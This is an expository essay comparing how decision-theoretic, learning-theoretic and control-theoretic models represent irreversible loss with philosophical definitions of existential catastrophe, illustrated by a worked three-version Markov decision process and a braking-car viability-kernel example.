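# How formal models of catastrophe represent irreversible loss, and how they differ from existential risk

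## What irreversible loss means in a decision model

Formal models of catastrophe are mathematical descriptions of choices in which a single mistake can mean losing everything that would have followed. Some of the models built in decision theory, learning theory and control theory contain states with no exit. Others allow losses of any size, include constraints that the decision maker may never break, score a plan by its worst outcomes, or identify the states from which failure is inevitable. Philosophers have worked separately on existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and their work also relies heavily on the idea of irreparable damage.

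The word "irreversible" appears throughout this literature with more than one meaning. In one sense, every loss is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that time is linear, so a person who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Because this sense covers both a tennis match and the extinction of a species, we need to distinguish kinds of irreversibility, which we can do with a simple model of decisions over time.

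### States, actions and rewards

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which divides time into periods. At the start of each period, the world is in some state, a description of everything that affects what can happen next. A decision maker, called the agent, chooses an action. The agent then receives a reward, a single number for how well the period went, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent may not know those probabilities. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

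To compare policies, the modeller has to add up rewards, and the sum depends on the horizon, the number of periods over which outcomes count. A finite horizon gives a finite total. Over an infinite horizon the total may itself be infinite, and then it cannot rank anything. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, review the two usual remedies. One is to take the long-run average reward per period. The other, which is more popular, is to multiply each further period's reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

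r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 300 periods away counts for about 5% of the same reward now.

The discount factor γ can represent a preference for earlier rewards, as an interest rate does, or a chance that everything stops. In the second case, the agent has a probability of 1 − γ in each period of entering an absorbing state (one it never leaves) that pays 0 forever. Ordinary discounting can therefore be read as a model of catastrophe, but a crude one, because the chance is the same in every state and for every action. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that it may be inaccurate where termination depends on what the agent does. If the agent can cause or avoid a catastrophe, the modeller has to include it in the states.

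An absorbing state can be good, such as the end of a game the agent has won. Learning theorists call the bad case a "trap", which the agent cannot leave and where the best reward it can still get is lower than before it entered.

### Three falls that look the same

Suppose an agent starts in a state called Normal and chooses between two actions each period. Cautious earns 1 and keeps the agent in Normal. Bold earns 1.5 but has a 1% chance of causing a fall; otherwise the agent stays in Normal. Every period in a fallen state earns 0, whatever the agent does there. The three versions of this example differ only in what can happen after the fall.

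| Version | Reward in the first fallen period | What can follow | Chance of ever returning to Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A 10% chance of return in each fallen period | 1 |
| B | 0 | No return | 0 |
| C | 0 | A single 1% chance of return, then permanent loss | 0.01 |

In version A, the chance that the agent is still in the fallen state shrinks by a tenth each period and tends to zero, so the agent is certain to recover eventually. In version B, the fallen state is absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave it. In version C, the agent gets one try at recovery, and if that fails, it moves to an absorbing state where the reward is also 0.

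During the first fallen period, the agent cannot tell the three apart by observation, because each has the same history, a reward of 0, and the same two available actions. The three differ only in the probabilities of what happens next.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) built simulated robot tasks in which they could vary how much of the environment was beyond recovery. They point to a flaw in a popular method for detecting irreversible steps, which trains a classifier to guess whether two successive states appear in their true order. If the classifier cannot determine the order, the method treats the step as reversible. But when an object has fallen to the floor out of the robot's reach and lies still, two successive pictures of it are identical in either order, so the classifier cannot distinguish this permanent loss from an object harmlessly at rest.

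Shaik and Venkataraman paired each task with a twin of the same shape to isolate the effect of irreversibility. In one task, a simple simulated robot crosses a corridor containing a sink that pulls inward harder than the robot can push. The twin has a sink of the same size and in the same position, but it pulls with only 0.8 of the robot's maximum force, so the robot can escape. When the sink was at its largest, learning agents that got no outside resets got stuck for good in nearly every run of the first task and in no runs of the twin.

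### Four claims in one word

Someone who describes a fall as irreversible may mean that no policy leads back. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state in which the agent took the action. An action with degree 0 is irreversible and one with degree 1 is reversible. The same idea applied to states gives the strictest notion of irreversible loss. A state is unconditionally unrecoverable if no policy can lead from it back to what was lost, even with luck. The fallen state in version B meets this condition. In version C, the first fallen state does not meet it, but the state after the failed try does.

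It matters whether "irreversible" describes a state or an action. In version B, Bold has a degree of reversibility of 0.99 because it usually leaves the agent in Normal, even though the agent can't recover from the state it occasionally leads to. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) would class Bold as irreversible, because its test requires a way back from every possible outcome.

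A claim about every policy is also hard to check. Shaik and Venkataraman save the full state of the simulator, run recovery routines designed for the task, and label the state irreversible if all of them fail. They describe these labels as conservative, but the labels could overstate irreversibility, because the routines may all fail on a state from which recovery is possible.

A weaker claim is that return is possible but very unlikely, as in version C. Canonaco and colleagues distinguish weak reversibility, where the agent may get back, from strong reversibility, where some policy guarantees it. The fall in version C is only weakly reversible, while the fall in version A is strongly reversible, although no fixed number of periods is sure to be enough. Their models contain no probabilities, so a 1% chance and a 99% chance of return fall into the same class. The models do measure the cost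 of reversal. In their example of a shopping agent, taking an item back out of the cart costs 1 unit. Undoing an order that has already shipped and returning the item to the cart costs at least 12, with no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it.

Learning theorists often require only that the chance of return be above zero. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) explains that in a communicating MDP, some policy gives a non-zero chance of moving from any state to any other. If there are finitely many states, an agent that fails can try again from wherever it lands, and with unlimited attempts it eventually succeeds. Version A is communicating, and would still be if the 10% were one in a million. Version C is not, because a failed attempt leaves the agent in a state from which it cannot try again.

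In other cases, a way back exists but the agent will not take it. *There Is No Turning Back* has a separate measure for this, the chance of return under a given policy. *Learning to Undo* (2025) estimates something close to this measure. The agent logs each step, counts it as reversible if the agent returns to the earlier state within K steps, and keeps a running average. An agent that never uses an available way back therefore produces the same log as an agent that has none.

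An agent may fail to take a way back that exists because it does not know which way is the right one. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that considers two worlds equally likely, where the route home starts with a different action in each. The agent is certain that a return policy exists but does not know which one it is. They conclude that the existence of some return policy in each possible world is too weak a test of safety, and they require a single policy that brings the agent home with a chosen probability, averaged over all the worlds it considers possible.

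Another reason is that recovery may depend on somebody else. A robot helicopter cannot recover on its own after a crash, but a person can pick it up. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how to include such help in the model, by giving the agent an extra action that requests an intervention and a limited budget for using it. In the helicopter's case, a policy leads back only if the model includes that action. Whether "no policy leads back" is true therefore always depends on which actions the modeller includes, and the modeller may leave out a rescue that would come or include one that nobody will send.

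The last claim concerns value. A loss is uncompensable if later gains cannot make up for it, whether or not the agent can return to its earlier state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls such errors irreparable. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. A garage may restore the car to its earlier condition, but the people it hit are no better off.

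An uncompensable loss and an unrecoverable state can occur separately. An agent that moves permanently into a state with higher reward can never return, but it has lost nothing. In version A the agent does return, and the extra half unit of reward from Bold can eventually make up for the reward lost while on the ground, so the loss is compensable. Version B has both an uncompensable loss and an unrecoverable state. None of the three versions has an uncompensable loss after which the agent can return to Normal. A modeller could add one by attaching a very large negative reward to falling in version A. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, list the two corresponding ways to model irreparable error when reward is the only objective: rewards that can be negative without limit, and inescapable states with poor reward.

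Published work uses "irreversible" for different kinds of loss. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) sorted 178 risk factors from 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning into three grades of harm. They classed 57 as "reversible", where the agent can still reach its goal with no loss of final reward; 74 as "irreversible", where it can reach the goal but loses some reward; and 47 as "blocking", where it can no longer reach the goal. Canonaco and colleagues instead use "irreversible" for cases where a way back is not guaranteed, or not even possible. Legal writing has a similar double use. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) applies "irreparable" both to losses where nothing can restore the earlier state and to losses where whatever people can do falls short.

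### Recovery, horizon and lost value

Three questions help show how a model treats irreversible loss. The first is what the modeller has assumed about recovery. Modellers very often assume that it is always possible. Much of reinforcement learning theory deals only with ergodic MDPs, in which, from any state, some policy reaches any other state with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that there is no real danger in such an environment. Moldovan and Abbeel complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. Another common assumption, periodic resets to the start, has much the same effect. Either assumption rules out versions B and C before the analysis begins.

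Whether a loss counts as irreversible also depends on the horizon over which outcomes matter. If a fall is reversible only when the agent recovers within a period or two, most falls in version A look permanent. Discounting also limits the horizon, though less visibly, so a discounted model can include a permanent loss and still give its permanence almost no weight. Cohen and colleagues define the effective horizon as the number of periods after which the discounted weight of everything still to come drops to some small fraction of the total. With γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 5%, the effective horizon is about 300 periods, and a loss that lasts 300 periods is nearly as bad as one that lasts for ever.

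Modellers also differ in what they treat as lost value. It may be reward or access to a particular state. In control theory, the modeller may instead declare a failure set, a group of states that the system must never enter, without assigning those states a numerical value. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave open what the destruction of an agent amounts to. They suggest that it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations and rewards. The second can be true without the first, since an agent with no influence could still receive a steady positive reward for ever.

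A single number may also be the wrong measure of irreversible loss. Sunstein distinguishes two things environmentalists mean when they call a harm irreversible. One is the loss of options, which gives people a reason to pay now for flexibility later; he thinks this meaning fits climate change best. The other is the loss of something qualitatively distinctive, such as a species, which differs in kind from whatever might replace it, though its value is not infinite. An MDP can represent lost options directly, as states the agent can no longer reach and rewards it can no longer earn. The loss of a species is harder to represent, because an MDP measures all rewards on one scale, which implies that enough of some other good would always make up for a finite loss.

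## How existential catastrophe is defined

Definitions of existential catastrophe usually measure the value of humanity's whole future on one scale, much as an MDP does with rewards, and count the events that remove most of that value. Philosophers disagree about whether such an event removes value that would in fact have come about, value that people could reasonably expect, or the possibility of a very good future. They also disagree about whether the loss has to be permanent. Human extinction qualifies on nearly every account, so the disagreements show up in cases like versions A and C of the fall, where the agent may get back.

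### Three definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into this debate in 2002, and his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gives the definition that later writers quote most often. An existential risk, on this definition, threatens either to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing in a desirable way. The risk is the chance of such an event, and the event is the existential catastrophe. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, says that writers often confuse the two. In version B of the running example, Bold carries a 1% risk each time the agent chooses it, and the fall is the catastrophe.

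In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". By this he means that humanity gets locked into a bad set of futures, which could be a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or a dystopia where civilisation survives but has little or no value. Ord leaves the threshold vague. As quoted in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery", provided that most of the potential is gone and very little remains. For slow disasters such as climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before the worst harm.

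Ord had co-written a different definition five years earlier, in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015). The paper starts with a simple definition: an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord test it on a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world, prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and kills everyone. On the simple definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage was done when the regime took over, and Bostrom's definition counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

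Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something that people have the same reasons to avoid. If it is one, and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential comes in degrees and define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". By value they mean whatever we care about, and they have objective probabilities in mind.

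This definition allows several catastrophes in a row. If a regime takes over and the last hope of escape later disappears, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two catastrophes, because the second event removes most of the expected value that remained after the first. An escape would instead be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event after which expected value is much higher than before. Their historical example is the origin of life. The term comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's word "eucatastrophe", for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

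### Premature extinction and value lost in fact

The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys possible definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), starting with the extinction of the human species. She corrects this definition in two ways. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to be premature extinction. Second, it would not be a disaster in itself if *Homo sapiens* evolved into, or gave way to, another intelligent and sentient species. The best version of the definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

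That still leaves out much of what worries people who study existential risk. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war that reduces the survivors to subsistence for good, and warming that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support. To include such cases, she looks for definitions that cover any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

The yardstick works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which some philosophers deny. They may give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, or they may think that humans do more harm to other species than good to themselves. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction is enormously bad. The running example builds in the same assumption, since Normal yields 1 each period and the absorbing state yields 0. If Normal yielded −1, falling into the absorbing state would be a gain.

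One way to apply the yardstick is to measure how much value an event destroys once all its consequences are in. Nobody can know this at the time. If a dictatorship takes over with the help of AI and seems almost certain to be permanent, there is still a small chance that it will prove short-lived, in which case the takeover was never an existential catastrophe. In version C, an observer who sees the fall would have to wait for the single attempt at recovery before knowing whether to call the fall an existential catastrophe. The *risk* of existential catastrophe would still make sense beforehand, as the chance that an event turns out to have destroyed most of the future's value.

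Greaves also considers a case in which helping a stranger across the road slightly changes who meets whom, and therefore which people are born. If one of those people sets up a permanent world dictatorship a century later, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe on this definition. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but possibly right, and notes that it would give nobody a reason to stop helping strangers, since refusing to help is just as likely to have such an effect.

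Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would rule out this case, along with the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, because most of the harm of extinction or a permanent dictatorship also lies in the future that it removes. A defender could instead count only harms that follow from the event in a reasonably predictable way, but Greaves points out that this is already close to a definition in terms of expected value.

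### Expected value lost

Greaves writes the expected-value definition as an inequality. In its first version, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|C)] > α (E[V, p] − E[V, p(·|X)])

The symbols have these meanings:

- V gives a value to each way that the whole of history could go.
- p gives the probability of each of those histories, on all the evidence that the person making the judgement has at that time.
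- E[V, p] is the expected value, the average of V weighted by those probabilities.
- p(·|C) is what the probabilities become once we take it as given that C happens.
- X is the proposition that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly.
- α is the threshold, a number below 1 that stands for "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

The left side is the drop in expected value that comes with C. The bracket on the right is the loss from immediate painless extinction, which Greaves uses to measure the expected value of humanity's future. Value unrelated to humanity, such as the pleasures of distant aliens, appears in both terms of the bracket and cancels out, as does the choice of zero point on the scale. If extinction would mean a loss of 100 units and α is 0.9, an event must reduce expected value by more than 90 units to qualify. The loss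 can also be greater than that from extinction. For example, a permanent state that yields −1 per period would be worth −100 at γ = 0.99, so falling into it from Normal would mean a loss of 200% of the future's value.

Greaves illustrates a problem with p(·|C) using a case called Secret Lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime has AI technology that makes it permanent, which only its inner circle knows. Then everyone else finds out. The discovery makes the future look far worse, but it seems wrong to call the discovery a catastrophe, because the catastrophe happened at the takeover.

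For example, suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, which would make the future worth 0, and a 90% chance that it is not, which would make the future worth 100. The expected value is 90. If they then discover evidence that only a permanent regime would produce, the expected value falls to 0, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe under the inequality.

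Greaves avoids this result by replacing ordinary conditional probability with "counterfactual imaging", an operation from causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause. Imaging on the discovery means working out what would happen *if* the discovery were made, keeping fixed whatever the discovery does not cause. Finding evidence of a permanent regime does not make the regime permanent. Therefore, of the worlds that people consider possible, the 10% with a permanent regime become worlds where people discover the truth, and the other 90% become worlds where people find misleading evidence. The expected value stays at 90, so the discovery causes no loss.

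Whether the takeover itself counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how it is described. With the same numbers, a future worth 100 before the takeover is worth 90 after "a dictatorship takes over" and 0 after "a permanent dictatorship takes over". The second description passes the test, but the first fails because the inequality uses the evidence people have, and they think the dictatorship is unlikely to be permanent.

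Another solution is to use objective chances to compare the expected value before and after the event. Greaves means the kind of chance President Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even", rather than the chances of fundamental physics, which may be deterministic. On this approach, the takeover destroys humanity's prospects whether or not anybody knows about it, and the discovery does not change them. Greaves still leans towards evidence and imaging, because it is unclear whether psychology, social science or some other level of description should supply the chances. In an MDP, the modeller settles that question by choosing the states and the probabilities of moving between them.

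Using the evidence people have also makes past catastrophes hard to classify. Suppose everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year. By 2023 their probabilities already reflect the takeover, so taking it as given doesn't change them, and the inequality no longer classes it as an existential catastrophe. Greaves answers that the takeover *was* one, relative to the evidence people had before it happened.

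### The three falls measured

The inequality is easy to apply to the running example because the model specifies all the probabilities and the state contains everything relevant to the future. Suppose the agent has just fallen and will play Cautious whenever it is in Normal. Let N be the value of being in Normal and F the value of being in the first fallen state. The benchmark, immediate extinction, has a value of 0.

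In Normal the agent receives 1 now and is still in Normal next period, so N = 1 + γN, which gives N = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, N is 100. In version A the agent receives 0 now, then has a 10% chance of returning and a 90% chance of staying down:

F = γ(0.1N + 0.9F), so F = 0.1γN / (1 − 0.9γ)

With γ = 0.99, F is 90.8. In version B, F is 0. In version C, the agent has a single 1% chance of returning, so F = 0.01γN, or 0.99.

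| Version | Value after the fall, γ = 0.99 (Normal = 100) | Share lost | Value after the fall, γ = 0.8 (Normal = 5) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.8 | 9% | 1.43 | 71% |
| B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| C | 0.99 | 99% | 0.04 | 99% |

With γ = 0.99, the falls in B and C are existential catastrophes at a threshold of either 50% or 90%, and the fall in A is not one at either threshold, as one would hope. Version C also contains two catastrophes in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's sense. The fall takes the value from 100 to 0.99, and a failed attempt at recovery takes it from 0.99 to 0. The second loss is less than one hundredth as large as the first, but it removes everything that was left. A definition that uses fractions of the *remaining* value can therefore give the same label to losses of very different sizes.

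With γ = 0.8, the fall in version A loses 71% of the value of Normal, even though the agent is certain to return, so it is now an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%. The share lost in version A is (1 − γ)/(1 − 0.9γ), which exceeds 50% when γ is below about 0.91 and 90% when γ is below about 0.53. In version C the share lost is 1 − 0.01γ, which is never below 99%. The discount factor hardly affects the loss in C, which comes almost entirely from the small chance of ever returning. It matters more in A because the loss there comes from the wait to return, which lasts ten periods on average, and a lower discount factor reduces the value of everything after the wait.

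Whether the 71% represents a real loss depends on what the discount factor stands for. If γ = 0.8 represents a 20% chance each period that everything stops, the agent in version A has a 29% chance of getting up and returning before that happens, and a 71% chance of never returning. If γ = 0.8 only represents a preference for earlier rewards, the agent does return, and the 71% reflects only that preference.

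Ord rejects discounting of the second kind, pure time preference. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he points out that a pure time preference of 1% a year would make an older brother's life matter more than a younger brother's, even if their lives were equally long and good. It would also make what happens in 10,000 years far more important than what happens in 11,000. At that rate, the difference is a factor of more than 20,000. He accepts discounting money for the more ordinary reason that people have more use for it earlier.

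With no discounting and a horizon of a million periods, the fall in version A removes about 10 units out of a million, or 0.001 per cent, which is too little to count as existential at any plausible threshold. But a long future then outweighs almost anything in the present. A review of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books sides with him against discounting but warns that counting the future at full value would threaten to make us its "moral slaves".

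### What counts as potential

Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential, and Greaves asks what potential could be. One suggestion, which Ord discusses in an endnote, is that it is the value of the best future still possible. A future that has become impossible can't become possible again, so potential in this sense can never rise, and any loss of it would be irreversible by definition. This is close to the idea of an unconditionally unrecoverable state.

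Greaves gives two reasons why this doesn't work. The first is that, strictly speaking, almost nothing ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could restore humanity down to the last atom. The best possible future would then be as good after extinction as before it, so extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe.

Her other reason is a case that needs no exotic physics, which she calls Dictatorship with Narrow Escape Hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is a chance of around 1% that someone will overthrow it. Greaves thinks the takeover is still an existential catastrophe despite that chance. Yet the best possible future, in which the regime is overthrown, may be nearly as good as the best future before the takeover. Version C gives the same result in numbers. If the agent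 is lucky, it returns to Normal after one period, and at γ = 0.99 that future is worth 99. The fall therefore lowers the value of the best future by 1%, but lowers expected value by 99%. Control theory also distinguishes between possible and probable return, which correspond to different kinds of reachability.

Ord seems to have meant potential less literally. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he describes it as the value of the best "realistically realizable" worlds. That excludes quantum miracles, and perhaps a 1% chance of escape too. But Greaves argues that a realistic possibility differs from a bare one only in how probable it is. Once probabilities matter, she sees no good reason to ignore every future below some threshold. It is more natural to weight every future by its probability, which makes potential the same thing as expected value.

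Greaves also considers a reading, mentioned by Ord, in which potential is the expected value of the future *if humanity follows the best possible course of action*. She thinks this is unhelpful, because many existential catastrophes are bad precisely because people will not do what is best. For example, a permanent dictator would step down if humanity behaved as well as it could, so this reading would not count the dictatorship as a loss of potential.

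The two readings differ if version B gains an action, Repair, that takes the agent from the fallen state back to Normal with certainty, but the agent never chooses it. On the best-policy reading, the fallen state is worth 99 at γ = 0.99 because the agent could repair the damage at once, so the fall reduces value by only 1%. If the fallen state is instead valued by what the agent will actually do, it is worth 0 and all the value is lost. In the original versions, the two readings give the same result because nothing the agent does in a fallen state makes any difference.

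Still, one reason to distinguish potential from expected value is that humanity might avoid every catastrophe, keep all its options open and never use them well. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* describes such outcomes as nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe, and possibly worse, when compared with what civilisation could have achieved. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* also distinguishes between humanity losing its potential and keeping it but wasting it. Expected value alone can show that both outcomes are bad, but not which one has happened. The best-policy reading does draw that distinction, despite its faults.

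Losses of potential and of expected value also differ when the best futures are unlikely. Ord says that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilisation, then locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe, for instance by permanently giving up further technological progress. He compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child, which may cause the child no immediate suffering. Suppose that humanity has a 0.5% chance of a future worth 1,000, and will otherwise have one worth 10. The expected value is just under 15. An event that locks in the future worth 10 removes 99% of the value of the best future, but only about 33% of the expected value. This would probably be an existential catastrophe under Ord's wording, but not under the inequality, even at a threshold of 50%.

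It is hard to say which answer is right. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed in 2015 that Bostrom's approach compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach, so failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. They found it more natural to think in terms of events. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, they would say that a eucatastrophe failed to happen, not that the planet suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Greaves's conclusion that the two approaches are equivalent holds only if one accepts her reading of potential. Ord says he deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines our potential.

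### Permanence

A loss does not have to last to satisfy the inequality. Greaves illustrates this with an admittedly unrealistic case called Short-lived Astronomical Suffering. A powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in the 21st century, more than the total number expected to live from 2200 onwards, and tortures them all throughout their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the expected value lost is as great as in premature extinction, so the episode satisfies the inequality and counts as an existential catastrophe.

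A similar case arises in the running example if the fallen state gives a reward of −100 for one period and the agent then returns to Normal with certainty. With γ = 0.99, the fallen state is worth −100 + 0.99 × 100 = −1, so the fall reduces value by 101, while immediate extinction would reduce it by only 100. The loss from the fall exceeds any threshold that Greaves allows, even though the agent recovers completely.

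Bostrom's definition excludes the case because it requires a "permanent" destruction of potential. Ord's short definition does not contain the word, but Greaves notes that his discussion makes clear he intends it. She also adds permanence to her own preferred definition, which requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". Her grounds are practical, since the loss is spread across the whole future in all the realistic cases that people worry about, and the extra word directs attention to those cases. It also makes the definition narrower and more complicated.

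Ord also uses permanence to explain why the present generation has a special responsibility. Future generations will probably be richer and more capable than we are, but in the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord says that existential catastrophes cause irrevocable losses. If civilisation collapses beyond recovery this century, nobody later will be able to put it right. A temporary disaster, however terrible, leaves later generations able to rebuild.

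Greaves points out that "permanent loss" can mean two things. The sadist's actions reduce the total value of everything from the 2020s on, and that will always be true. In this sense every loss is permanent, including Sunstein's lost afternoon. The useful sense depends on the value of the future measured afresh from each later date. After 2200, the remaining future is as good as it would have been otherwise, so the loss was temporary.

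This test removes the awkward result for version A at γ = 0.8. Calculated at the moment of the fall, the expected value of the future from then on is 71% lower than in Normal. The shortfall is 47% for the future starting four periods later, since the agent may have returned by then, and about 9% for the future starting twenty periods later. By this test, version A therefore contains no permanent loss at any discount factor.

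Version C is harder to classify because it raises again the objection that Cotton-Barratt and Ord made to Bostrom. If permanence depends on how things turn out, the fall is an existential catastrophe in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case it never was one. The alternative is to judge permanence by expectation at the time of the fall. The agent's expected value from any later date onwards is then 99% lower than in Normal, so the loss counts as permanent, and a lucky escape would be a eucatastrophe that follows a real catastrophe. Greaves describes the narrow escape hatch this way. Ord similarly allows for a remote chance of recovery, so his "destruction" of potential does not require a state from which recovery is impossible.

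A loss can also be permanent without being large. Every year, the expansion of the universe carries entire galaxies permanently beyond humanity's reach. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that this is no reason to rush into space, because what matters is the relative reduction in our potential, and each year's loss is only about one part in five billion.

A slow recovery makes a loss temporary only if enough time remains, so estimates of how quickly civilisation could rebuild matter as well as estimates of whether it would. Suppose the chance of return in version A were 0.1% per period instead of 10%. The agent would wait 1,000 periods on average. In an undiscounted future of a million periods, the agent would lose about 0.1% of the total by waiting. If the future lasted only 500 periods, the agent would have about a 39% chance of returning before the end.

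## Reachability and the states from which failure cannot be avoided

Control theorists, who design the rules that steer machines, often model catastrophe without assigning any value to the future. The modeller specifies which states count as failure, then works out from which other states the system can still avoid them. This approach has no counterpart to Greaves's threshold of 90% or 50%, because a state either belongs to the failure set or does not.

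### The car that can no longer stop

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) describe two cars approaching a pedestrian. One can still slow down in time, but the other is so close and so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. The main difficulty is that neither car has yet broken a rule that only forbids collisions, so the rule gives no warning until it is too late. Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a failure but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one.

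The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can stay out of the failure set forever. Every state outside the kernel is either a failure already or irrecoverable, at least in a deterministic system. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, point out that such a system can stay in the kernel indefinitely but fails within a finite time once it leaves. The second car was therefore lost when it left the kernel, some moments before the impact. Ord likewise dates slow catastrophes to the point of no return.

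### Finding the kernel by elimination

We can find the kernel by repeatedly removing states from which no action leads to a remaining state. Suppose the car travels at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per period. In each period the driver changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The car fails when its distance to the pedestrian reaches 0.

We start with every state that is not a failure and first remove those from which every action leads to a collision in the next period. We only need to check the hardest braking. At speed 2 with 1 cell left, the car slows to speed 1, moves 1 cell and hits the pedestrian. At speed 3 with 1 or 2 cells left, it slows to speed 2 and also hits, so we remove all three states. Speed 3 with 3 cells left survives the first pass, because braking takes the car to speed 2 with 1 cell left, which is not a collision. But the first pass removed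 that state, so the second pass removes this one too. The third pass removes nothing, so the remaining states are the kernel. At speed 3, the car therefore needs at least 4 cells to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write each pass as

Kₖ₊₁ = Kₖ ∩ Pre(Kₖ)

K₀ is the set of states that are not failures, and Pre(K) is the set of states from which some action leads into K with probability 1. Kₖ contains the states from which the agent can be sure of staying safe for the next k periods. Wang and Zhang prove that these sets shrink to exactly the viability kernel. The proof requires K₀ to be closed, the set of actions to be closed and bounded, and transition probabilities to vary continuously with the state and action.

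The pass in which a state disappears shows how long the agent can postpone failure. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if failure is certain within k periods whatever the agent does. Speed 2 with 1 cell left is 1-irrecoverable, and speed 3 with 3 cells left is 2-irrecoverable. Tan and colleagues assume that a single limit on k covers all irrecoverable states, since otherwise the agent would need perfect knowledge of the dynamics over arbitrarily long periods. Thomas and colleagues assume the same, and for a car the limit is the time it takes to stop. The assumption is harder to justify for slow disasters, where centuries may pass between the point of no return and failure.

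A distant failure is also harder to detect. Tan and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 for each period without failure and use the values to separate safe states from doomed ones. With γ = 0.99, a safe state is worth 100. A doomed state ten periods from failure is worth less than 10, but one 300 periods from failure is worth about 95, so a small error in the estimate could make the second look safe.

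### Chances instead of certainties

If outcomes depend on chance, each policy has some probability of ever entering the failure set. Wang and Zhang take the lowest probability that any policy can achieve from a given state, and define the kernel as the states where that probability is 0. In the running example, let the failure set be the state of permanent loss, which is the fallen state in version B and the state after the failed recovery attempt in version C. Version A has no such state. The lowest probability of failure from Normal is 0 in every version, because the agent can play Cautious forever. From the first fallen state, it is 0 in A, 1 in B and 0.99 in C.

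When chance is involved, as in Version C, permanent loss need not be certain from a state outside the kernel. The first fallen state is outside the kernel because no policy is sure to avoid permanent loss from there. But the state isn't irrecoverable, since the agent escapes one time in a hundred, as humanity might in Greaves's example of a dictatorship with an escape hatch. A state from which escape is impossible is also outside the kernel, but the two states differ in the lowest achievable probability of permanent loss.

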